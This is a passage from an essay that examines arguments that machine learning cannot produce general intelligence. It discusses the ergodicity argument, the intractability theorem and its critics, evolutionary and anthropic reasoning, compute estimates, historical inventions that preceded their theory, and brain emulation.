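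Someone who starts with $100 is equally likely to have $225, $90, $90 or $36 after two rounds. The average is $110.25, but three of the four outcomes are losses. The gap grows quickly:

| Rounds played | Average over all possible outcomes | Player with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | about $13,150 | about $0.52 |

A tiny number of very lucky players pull the average up, while almost everybody goes broke.

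The example shows that the average over many cases can be a very poor guide to any one of them, but not that non-ergodic processes are hard to model. The rules of the game fit in one sentence, and a modeller who averages the logarithm of the growth factor, rather than the factor itself, gets the right long-run answer for nearly every player. The bag of coins is even easier to model, because you can identify the coin from one toss.

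Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the game is simple and say it doesn't generalise to real complex systems, because these lack its regularity. That may be so, but then non-ergodicity isn't what makes a system impossible to model. The argument depends on the further claim that human behaviour and its surroundings have too little regularity for any model to use, which the definition of ergodicity doesn't support.

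### Learning from a past that differs from the future

The essay applies the concept to machine learning. Developers hope that a network with low average error on its training examples will also have low average error in use. Statistical theory guarantees this only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning that the same kinds of cases occur with the same frequencies. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition is never met for human intelligence, because people and their surroundings keep producing situations unlike earlier ones.

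They are right that the guarantee is missing. A program that learned from years of airline bookings would have forecast badly in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic grounded most flights. But people who had spent those years selling tickets also forecast badly. Brains, too, learn from past samples of a changing world without such a guarantee.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that brains are different because a brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. But every human brain has a structure shaped by evolution and a lifetime of learning, so none is wholly unprepared. A person can cope well in a strange city because much of it is familiar. Objects still fall, people still want things, and signs still point to places. If nothing in a situation resembled anything earlier, a person could respond well only by luck.

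So when people succeed in new situations, some regularity must have carried over from old ones, and a machine might learn the same regularity. To rule that out, Landgrebe and Smith would have to identify a kind of regularity that brains can use and trained networks can't. The missing guarantee isn't such a difference, because brains lack it too. And since Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, they can't say that brains succeed by non-physical means.

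They also predict, more specifically, that machines won't cope with sequences of tokens "that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is false. Song and Ye's clock-arithmetic networks solved division problems that the researchers had kept out of the training set, and by Shieber's figures a conversation of more than a few sentences is almost certain to be new. Examples from a different distribution are a harder test than new examples from the same one, and the failures in obscure programming languages on EsoLang-Bench suggest that such a change can hurt models badly. But the size of the effect varies with the model and the task, and the argument holds only if no machine can overcome it.

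### What a computer could do in principle

Landgrebe and Smith consider two theoretical replies. One appeals to universal approximation theorems, which mathematicians proved in the late 1980s. These theorems show that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, some network with a single layer of intermediate units between input and output matches the function to within that margin everywhere on the range. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, then some network should be able to produce it.

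Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. It also covers one fixed function on a bounded range, while inputs from the world keep falling outside any range the builders had in mind. They doubt that there is any stable function to approximate. They are right about training, so nobody can use the theorem to prove that AGI is feasible. The theorem also adds little to Block's table, which already showed that a suitable function exists for any conversation of limited length.

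The other reply is Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical object, including a brain. In his 1985 version, that computer is a quantum computer.

Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation needs equations and a starting state. For a brain, the starting state is the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings that the brain exchanges energy with. Nobody can measure that state. This is a good objection to building AGI by copying a brain particle by particle, but Deutsch used the principle only to argue that a suitable program exists.

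They add that even a perfect simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment, because it would only reproduce one path of a non-ergodic system. But a living person is also one path of such a system and can't predict an open environment either, so this objection holds the machine to a higher standard than anyone applies to humans. If the simulated person reasoned, learned and answered questions as well as the original, they would be just as generally intelligent by any standard of performance.

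### Whether the model has to be complete

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, finds that much of the book's argument depends on the premise that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, replies that AI researchers want to produce cognition, regardless of how people produce it. There is also no standard brain to copy. Human abilities vary, and an AGI would only have to fall within the human range.

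Landgrebe and Smith have some evidence that intelligence needs the whole organism. In the 2026 essay, they point out that brain diseases and psychoactive drugs can disrupt thinking even when they affect only part of the system. This shows that some of the body's processes, perhaps many, matter to human thought. It doesn't show that all of them do, since people go on thinking after losing a leg or receiving an artificial heart valve. A machine with a different design also might not depend on the same processes, just as an electric car doesn't need the fuel pump that a gasoline car does.

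Rapaport also questions what "cannot" means in premise 3. It could mean that nobody now knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, or that no such method is possible. The argument needs the second meaning, but he finds that the book mostly supports the first, since it often refers to "existing" mathematics or "known" types of model. When Landgrebe and Smith claim that a revolution in mathematics won't help, they rely on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who had considered the matter. Rapaport compares this with Turing's proof about programs that never stop running, which derives a contradiction from the assumption that some program can always identify them. Landgrebe and Smith cite that result as an example of mathematical impossibility, but they offer no comparable proof.

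Rapaport's main reply is that an imperfect model may be good enough. The book requires self-driving cars to be so reliable that only a mathematical proof could guarantee it. People don't drive that reliably, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be a success. He adds that every model leaves things out, and that a thinker who left nothing out would have too much information to act on. For example, a balloonist needs to know the temperature and pressure of the air in the balloon, and would be hindered by a list of every molecule's position.

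Landgrebe and Smith answer, in a passage Rapaport quotes, that even an approximation of a complex system will fail, because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". In many such systems, as *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* explains, small differences at the start lead to large differences later. This is why forecasters can't predict the weather on a particular day next year.

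But exponential error does most harm to a forecast that nobody corrects. Suppose an error in a driver's picture of the road doubles every minute. After 20 minutes with closed eyes, the error would be about a million times as large. If the driver looks at the road every second and corrects the picture, the error grows by at most about 1.2% between looks. Intelligent behaviour usually relies on this kind of correction. Neither a person nor a machine can predict how an hour's conversation will go, but both can answer the last remark and then listen.

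The argument also applies to too many things. Landgrebe and Smith count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems, and Rapaport notes that their examples even include steam engines and computers. People build working steam engines and computers without a complete model of either. Premise 3 is therefore false if it covers every model good enough for engineering, because people have such models of steam engines. If it covers only complete models, it doesn't prevent anyone from building a complex system.

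General intelligence, unlike a steam engine, may still need a more accurate model than anyone can get, but Landgrebe and Smith haven't shown how accurate the model would have to be. Much of their essay is about audits that found flaws in the tests of AI models, and they concede that it would be a mistake to treat these flaws as proof of their thesis. A flawed test makes a high score poor evidence of ability, but it doesn't show that the ability is missing. They expect better tests to show that machines can't cope with constantly renewed problems they have never seen. This empirical prediction could turn out to be wrong even if no one ever finds a complete model of a brain.

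### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij and colleagues offer a formal proof, which Rapaport found lacking in Landgrebe and Smith. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to create a human-like AI from data about what people do in different situations. To make the result as strong as possible, they assume that her data contain no errors or bias and that she may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. They also assume that human thought is a kind of computation, which guarantees that a suitable program exists.

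Her problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is as follows.

The input is a number K and a way of drawing samples from a distribution D. Each sample is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it.

*Task:* find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A such that, with probability at least δ(n),

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of those that would be human-like in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. So |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like. If 50 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, this chance is 5%. The AI has to beat it by ε(n), which may be very small. The only condition on ε and δ is that they must not shrink faster than every function of the form 1/nᵈ, where d is a fixed number. If n is 100 and ε(n) is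 1/n², the AI in this example only has to behave like a person 5.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless prove that the problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in polynomial time, where the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. They conclude that real attempts to build human-like AI will use astronomical amounts of time and data as situations become more complex, and that any system engineers produce in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

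#### The steps of the proof

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. You can draw samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, and you must decide which of two cases holds, with a guarantee that one of them does. Either some efficient program of length at most k always predicts y from x, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

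The two cases are very different, but telling them apart is hard. The difficulty follows from a result in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022), which shows that learning efficient programs is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP.

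Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. You could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human behaviour in it. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so chance is ½.
2. Run her method many times on the samples, with K equal to k. Each run produces a program.
3. Test every program on fresh samples and keep the best.
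4. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, each run of her method has a reasonable chance of finding a program that beats a coin toss, so repeating the method many times will almost certainly find one. If no program of that length beats a coin toss, her method can't find one. The answer is almost certainly right in both cases, and every step is fast. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast way to solve an NP-hard problem, and so every problem in NP.

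#### The assumption and the result of October 2026

The theorem assumes that this can't happen. Because Hirahara's proof and the method above use random choices, the exact assumption is that some problems in NP have no fast randomised algorithm (written NP ⊄ BPP). This is similar to the better-known conjecture that P ≠ NP. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) describes both as widely believed but unproven.

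In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted a different conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT, a logic problem in NP, takes an amount of time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. The refutation doesn't contradict the assumption behind the theorem, because a method can be faster than exponential and still slower than every polynomial. For example, when n = 10,000, a method that takes 2 to the power √n steps needs about 10³⁰ steps, while n³ is 10¹² and 2ⁿ is a number with 3,011 digits.

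The refutation does weaken what van Rooij and colleagues infer from the theorem. "Intractable" means only that the computation required eventually outgrows every polynomial. Whether that amount is astronomical for the situations people deal with depends on how fast it grows, and the refutation removes one of the main reasons to expect nearly exponential growth in problems of this kind.

### Guerzhoy's objection to the proof

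The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy thinks that the theorem isn't about human behaviour. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D in two ways. When they introduce the problem, D is the distribution of things people do in different situations, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. This matters because step 1 above feeds Dr. Ingenia's method arbitrary strings of bits labelled as situations and behaviours. A method that works very well on real human behaviour might fail on those strings. It then wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

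The theorem shows that no fast method can learn every distribution of this kind, but not that human behaviour is among the unlearnable ones. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some simple functions are unlearnable in this sense.

Guerzhoy makes the gap obvious by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a large collection used to test image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no program could feasibly learn to label those photographs. But a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The same proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which takes very little computation.

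A problem can be hard in general and easy in the cases that matter. 3-SAT, for instance, is hard in general. It is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be met at once, when each condition can be met in any of three ways. If each can be met in only two ways, a computer can solve even long lists quickly. A proof that human behaviour is hard to learn therefore has to use facts about human behaviour, just as a proof that a particular list is hard has to use facts about that list.

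This is difficult because nobody has a mathematical definition of "human-like". The distribution of human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, people mostly speak in grammatical sentences, and chess players mostly make legal moves. A proof would have to describe this structure precisely enough to show that it doesn't help.

A proof would also have to deal with what Guerzhoy calls inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learner find some patterns more easily than others. The network that succeeded on ImageNet applied the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture, which suits photographs because a cat looks much the same on the left as on the right. A learner with suitable biases can be very good at one problem, even though no learner is good at every problem. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that suitable biases for AGI can't be found, not that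 anyone has found them or will.

#### Attempts to repair it

Van Rooij and her colleagues partly answer this by stressing that D isn't completely arbitrary, because an efficient computation has to be able to generate it, as they suppose one generates human behaviour. Guerzhoy replies that this excludes far too little, because a program that prints ungrammatical nonsense is also an efficient computation.

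A better answer might be that human thought is general enough to include the hard cases. With a pencil and enough patience, a person can follow almost any procedure. Suppose Alice encrypts her letters by hand with a secret key. Her behaviour is human, but if the code is good, a machine can't learn to predict what she writes, however long it watches her.

But no other person could predict it either, and we don't consider people less intelligent for that. Guerzhoy makes a similar point about secret keys. If you hide the key from the learner, the problem is impossible but uninteresting, and if the training data include Alice's working, it may become easy. A machine that could encrypt a letter with a key of its own would have the human ability that matters here.

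Existing chatbots give another reason to doubt that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Van Rooij and colleagues write that real AI systems fail even the very low standard in their definition. Suppose a behaviour is a typed reply of 100 characters, each a letter or a space. There are 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, such strings. At Shieber's figure of one bit per letter, only about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, are plausible English, so a random string has at most about one chance in 10¹¹³ of being a sensible reply. A chatbot that answered a 1,000-bit remark sensibly once in a thousand tries would beat chance by almost 1/n. Current chatbots do far better. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in most of its games.

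This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about what happens as n grows without limit, and no experiment can test that. Van Rooij and colleagues could also say that the chatbots would fail stricter tests, and they cite several studies in which apparent likeness to people disappeared under closer examination. But their definition doesn't require close likeness, and learning from human data meets it at the problem sizes anyone has tried.

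In 2026, van Rooij and Guest restated their conclusion in a psychology journal. They treated the theorem as established and wrote that the sun would die out before anyone created AGI through machine learning. They were mainly concerned about psychologists who use AI models as theories of the mind. In a Radboud University news item, they compared these models to tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them. A language model might similarly predict what people say without explaining how they think.

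That warning is sensible and doesn't depend on the theorem. In the 2024 paper, they call the opposite view "makeism", the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it. Dretske's son and his television kit are a counterexample to that belief even if building minds turns out to be easy. But the tide tables are a problem for anyone using van Rooij and Guest's work to defend the design-knowledge objection, because the tables worked without the theory.

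### Children and evolution

A child sees and hears a limited sample of what people do, and within a few years behaves recognisably like them. Some feasible process can therefore learn human-like behaviour from examples. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human thought, including learning, is computation, so they can't say that children learn this behaviour by some non-computational means.

They could say that a child doesn't face Dr. Ingenia's problem, because a child's brain doesn't have to learn every possible distribution. It starts with a structure that makes human languages and customs easy to learn. This is very plausible, but it relies on inductive bias. If the right bias makes the problem feasible for a child, it could make it feasible for a machine, and the theorem gives no reason to think that engineers can't find one.

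The hard part might then be finding the bias, which evolution did for the child. Guerzhoy considers the general claim that if P ≠ NP, no physical process can feasibly produce organisms with human-level language. Such organisms exist, so anyone who accepts the claim must believe either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. The second belief is coherent, since nobody would be here to discuss the event if it hadn't happened. But Guerzhoy thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP. It is simpler still to reject the claim and conclude that a physical process can feasibly produce such organisms.

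Van Rooij and colleagues didn't make that claim about evolution, and their theorem doesn't imply it. Before people existed, evolution had no samples of human behaviour to copy, and it didn't have to produce human-like behaviour, since any creature that survived and reproduced would do. The makers of an AGI have some of the same freedom, because they need a machine that can do people's intellectual work. A machine that proved theorems or designed bridges in a way no person would might count as a failure in AI-by-Learning and still be an AGI.

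## Evolution, and technologies that came before their theory

Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, so it is hard to see why engineers must understand intelligence before they can produce it.

Robert Mackenzie Beverley, an early critic of Darwin, found the idea absurd. In 1868 he protested that in Darwin's theory "Absolute Ignorance is the artificer", and that if the theory were true, then to make even a perfect machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". Dennett likes to quote the passage because he thinks it describes the theory correctly. He calls what evolution produces "competence without comprehension", and he thinks Turing discovered something similar about computers, which can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

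Premise 2 of the design-knowledge objection is about what people can build, so evolution doesn't refute it directly. But evolution does undermine one of the main reasons for believing it, which is that anything as intricate as intelligence must come from someone who understands it. People can also use selection themselves. Shepherds bred dogs that were good at herding sheep long before anyone knew about genes, although they started with an animal that was already fairly intelligent.

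In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) turned the point into an argument that AI is feasible. Evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and without miracles, so people can probably do it too, within centuries, and perhaps much faster than evolution did because they can think ahead. Chalmers was cautious about the date, writing that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

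He also listed ways to resist the argument. Evolution might have had supernatural help, relied on a process that isn't mechanical, needed a history too complicated for anyone to repeat, or been extraordinarily lucky. Luck is the hardest to dismiss, because evolution would look the same to us whether or not it had been extremely lucky.

### Whether evolution was lucky

The fact that we evolved doesn't by itself show that evolving intelligence is easy. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in every 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if it happened almost everywhere. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the evolutionary argument had ignored this observation selection effect.

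People disagree about what they should infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main views with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this, and you find that your room is one of the first ten.

On the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. After heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms. After tails, the chance was 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, which gives it a probability of 100/101.

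The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence that many people exist. Before you learn your room number, you should think tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Learning the number cancels this out and leaves you with even odds.

The second view makes the evolutionary argument very strong. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be vastly more observers like us, so our existence counts overwhelmingly against extreme luck. But Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if biologists found evidence making extreme luck a trillion trillion times more probable than easy evolution, someone who held this view should still bet against extreme luck at odds of ten billion dollars to a cent. Many people will distrust a principle that gives such confidence almost regardless of the biological evidence.

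On the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the existence of human intelligence gives us no evidence about how hard it was to evolve, because every evolved observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Other species can still give us evidence. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. We could have existed without clever octopuses or crows, so the selection effect doesn't explain them. They suggest that it isn't especially hard for a fairly clever animal to evolve from one with a simple nervous system.

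This evidence has gaps. The wormlike ancestor already had nerve cells, and evolving those might have been the unlikely step. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that evolution could never have extended to human-level thought. No other living species has reached that level, although humans may have prevented another from doing so.

#### The time evolution took

The timing of evolution gives another clue. Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to open a series of locks by trial and error, and you hear only about those who succeed. Some of the locks would normally take far longer than an hour. In the successful attempts, these hard locks all take about the same time, because anyone who spent longer on one ran out of time. The time left at the end is also about that long, so a small remainder suggests that there were many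 hard locks.

In evolution, a hard step is one that would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing n hard steps in a time t is proportional to tⁿ. So among planets where intelligence evolves within the habitable period T, the fraction where it evolves by time t is

(t/T)ⁿ

If the Earth is habitable for about 5.5 billion years and has 1.1 billion left, then t/T is 4.4/5.5, or 0.8.

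| Hard steps | Successful planets where intelligence evolves as early as here |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | about 1% |
| 100 | about 2 in 10 billion |

If there had been hundreds of hard steps, we would expect to have appeared much closer to the end of the habitable period. But the formula doesn't depend on how hard each step is, so a single step could still be arbitrarily improbable. The physicist Brandon Carter, who first used this kind of reasoning, concluded that intelligence is probably rare. He argued that the time it typically takes to evolve could be almost any length, so it would be a coincidence if it were close to the lifetime of a star. It is unlikely to be much shorter, because we would then have appeared earlier, so it is probably much longer.

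For AI, it matters where the hard steps were. If the origin of life was the hard step, engineers can ignore it, because they don't need to make a living cell. The model allows at most about one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, and the intelligence of octopuses and crows is evidence against hard steps between early nervous systems and clever animals. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the evidence is mixed and perhaps moderately supports the evolutionary argument.

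### The cost of repeating evolution

Even if evolution wasn't lucky, it was extremely slow and involved an enormous number of animals. Deutsch objected that an evolutionary search for AGI would have no suitable test. Someone who solved that problem would still need enough computing power to run the search.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing it would take to simulate every nervous system that has ever existed. They assumed about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at once, each with about 10⁵ neurons, for a total of 10²⁴, and multiplied this by ten to include other animals. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations to simulate one neuron for one second. More detailed models might take 10¹⁰, while models that treat groups of neurons together might need only one per neuron. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer would also have to run a billion times faster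 than real time.

The high estimate is 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴ operations per second, and the low estimate is 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴. The paper gives the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, so its low figure is a thousand times smaller than the product of its inputs. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, which gives the totals below.

The largest training run with a published estimate is GPT-6 Astra's, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, according to a December 2026 note by Our World in Data. There may have been larger runs, because the underlying database has no figure for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, a difference too small to matter here.

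| Estimate | Operations per second, for a year | Total operations | Compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end, as published | 10³¹ | 3 × 10³⁸ | 3 × 10¹¹ times as many |
| Low end, from the inputs | 10³⁴ | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10¹⁴ times as many |
| High end | 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 3 × 10²⁴ times as many |

Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, training runs would reach the three totals in about 16, 21 and 35 years. It probably won't continue for that long. Nesov expects the largest runs to reach about 2.2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2031, which implies only about 2.8-fold growth a year.

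But engineers wouldn't need to repeat evolution exactly. Natural selection wasn't selecting only for intelligence. Much of it acted on other traits, such as immune systems, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. An engineer could select directly for problem solving and test each candidate in a simple artificial world. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might cut the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude and saw no good way to tell which. A cut of 10 orders of magnitude would bring the published low estimate down to about 30 times the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. A cut of 25 would bring even the high estimate below what that training used. So the calculation shows that repeating evolution faithfully is hopeless for now, but not whether a shortcut is feasible.

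#### The shortcut developers took

The developers of language models avoided most of this work by training on things people had already made. Evolution had to produce creatures that could invent writing and arithmetic, while language models learn from existing writing, which includes many examples of arithmetic.

Text also provides much more information for making corrections than survival does. Natural selection depends on how many descendants each animal leaves, which is very little information from a whole lifetime. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens gets a separate score for its prediction of each one. The training program then calculates which direction to move every weight, whereas mutations are random. A random change to a single weight is in the wrong direction half the time, and a network with billions of weights can be changed in far more wrong directions.

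Language models are therefore poor evidence that intelligence can arise easily from nothing, because their training begins with the products of human intelligence. But training on human text doesn't give builders the theory that premise 2 requires. If premise 1 is true and nobody has a correct and complete theory of intelligence, the text can't contain one. It contains examples of intelligent people's work, which builders can use without understanding how those people did it.

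### Steam engines, vaccines, aircraft and bombs

People have often made things before they could explain them. The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston* gives the example of fire, which people used for cooking long before Antoine Lavoisier showed in the eighteenth century that burning is a reaction with oxygen. But fire occurs naturally, so an invented device is a better test of premise 2.

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and the outside air pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Scientists had discovered air pressure in the previous century, but nobody had a theory of how heat becomes work. Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of one in 1824, and others completed the basic laws of thermodynamics around 1850. By then, steam engines were driving factories, ships and trains.

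In the meantime, engineers had improved the engines by trial and error. Around 1770, John Smeaton ran a small engine repeatedly, changing one part at a time, and then built full-sized ones that were about twice as efficient as usual. He could not have known how much room for improvement remained. The later theory gives a limit that depends only on the temperatures at which an engine takes in and gives off heat, measured from absolute zero. If these are 100°C (373 K) and 20°C (293 K), the engine can turn at most 1 − 293/373, or about 21%, of the heat into work. Newcomen's engine turned less than 1% of it into work.

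Vaccination also came before its explanation. In 1796 Edward Jenner infected a boy with cowpox, a mild disease that country people believed protected them from smallpox. Weeks later he exposed the boy to smallpox, and the boy stayed well. Nobody then knew that viruses existed, and researchers didn't discover antibodies until the 1890s. But Jenner's method depended on the lucky existence of a mild relative of smallpox, and for more than 80 years nobody extended it successfully to other diseases. Louis Pasteur did so around 1880 by weakening microbes in the laboratory. He needed the theory that microbes cause disease to think of this, but he still couldn't explain immunity.

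The Wright brothers had some theory, and part of it was wrong. Engineers calculated a wing's lift by multiplying its area, the square of its speed, a number for its shape and a constant, generally taken to be 0.005. The brothers' 1901 glider produced far less lift than this predicted. They built a small wind tunnel, measured the lift of up to 200 model wings, and worked out from their own results that the constant should be about 0.0033, which reduces the predicted lift by a third. They flew in 1903. Most of the mathematical theory that explains a wing's lift came over the next fifteen years.

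Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that a builder of flying machines needs the idea of lift is therefore only partly right. The Wrights knew from measurements that a curved wing moving through air is pushed upwards, and by how much. That was enough to design an aeroplane.

Nuclear weapons are the best counterexample. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. If each split causes 0.9 further splits on average, a single split leads to a total of only ten (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …). If each causes two, the total after 80 generations is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. Ordinary uranium won't explode however much you pile up, because more than 99% of it is the wrong isotope.

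Someone experimenting with uranium without a theory would never have found a small, weak bomb to improve. Physicists had to explain how the atom splits, identify the rare isotope, and calculate that a practical quantity might be enough before governments would spend billions of dollars separating it. They understood the simpler of the two bomb designs well enough that the United States dropped a bomb of that design on Hiroshima without first testing a complete one.

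#### When trial and error works

Newcomen's engine was useful although it wasted nearly all its coal, and anyone could measure an improvement by how much water it raised per bushel of coal. The Wrights could test a model wing in minutes, and a slightly better wing gave slightly more lift. Jenner's trial was dangerous for the boy, but it was quick and the result was obvious. In these cases it was practical to try things, and people could tell whether they had done better. A bomb-maker had no working device to improve until nearly everything was right, and the material for one trial took years to produce.

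Language models are more like the steam engine in these respects. A poor network still predicts some words, a slightly better one gets a slightly better score, and developers can try out ideas on small networks before paying for a large one. It is less clear whether this holds all the way to general intelligence. Some ability might show no sign until several parts are in place, as with the bomb, and a falling prediction error wouldn't reveal that it was missing.

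These four cases can't show how often invention comes before theory, because anyone can choose examples to suit their argument. Successful inventions are also much better known than failures. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn other metals into gold, with plenty of trials and a clear test of success, and they failed because no chemical process can do it. It took nuclear physics to explain why and to provide a method that works on tiny amounts. A fair count would have to include all such projects, but most left few records.

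The steam engine, the vaccine and the clock-arithmetic network all refute premise 2 as a universal rule. If premise 2 is only the claim that intelligence resembles the bomb more than the steam engine, history doesn't settle whether it is true.

### Copying a brain

Builders might also do without a theory of intelligence by copying a brain part by part. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for what they called whole brain emulation. Researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to find all the neurons and their connections, and then run a model of the whole network on a computer. They would have to know how each kind of part behaves, but not how the parts together produce thought. This is close to what Dretske's son did with his television kit, except that the kit came with a manual, and the researchers would first have to work out the instructions by studying a brain.

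*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows the roadmap in distinguishing an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original, while an emulation gives them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on your diary might be a simulation of you. If someone asked it about a childhood event that the diary didn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation of your brain would either remember the event or report that it didn't. It would also get its structure from your past, whereas Swampman resembled Davidson by accident.

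The field has advanced a lot since 2008, but only for small animals. The table shows its state in 2025, as Zanichelli and colleagues found it.

| Animal | Wiring mapped in enough detail to show connections | Activity of single neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About ten complete nervous systems | About half the neurons |
| Fruit fly | Complete adult brains | Tens of thousands of neurons |
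| Young zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, tracing still being checked | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, about 120,000 neurons | About a million neurons, or 1% of the brain |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre, 104 neurons fully checked | Tiny samples, in hospital patients |

Models of the worm reproduce particular behaviours in a simulated body, and a model of the whole fly brain has correctly predicted how some of the fly's feeding and grooming circuits respond. Researchers have also run networks approaching the size of a human brain on large computer clusters, but they used very simplified neurons and had no real wiring diagram to copy.

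Cost is one obstacle to mapping a human brain. Mapping the worm cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would take $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron, for people to check the tracing. At $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Automatic tracing is quickly reducing the need for human checkers, so the real cost may be much lower.

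The more basic obstacle is that too little is known about the brain's parts. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strongly, or how chemicals such as hormones change their behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which of these details an emulation needs. They propose to find out by collecting every kind of data from worms, flies and young fish, building models, and checking where the models go wrong. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now expect a human brain to be emulated eventually, though probably not for a few decades.

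*The modern phlogiston*, the essay with the example of fire, raises a different objection. It argues that a computer model of a brain won't think, just as a flight simulator won't take you from Melbourne to London, and that engineers should instead build artificial brain tissue with the same physics as the real thing. But the comparison works only for some activities. It fails for mathematics, because a proof written by a simulated mathematician is still a proof, and other mathematicians can use it. An emulated brain could therefore do intellectual work, even if it lacked something else that a real brain has.

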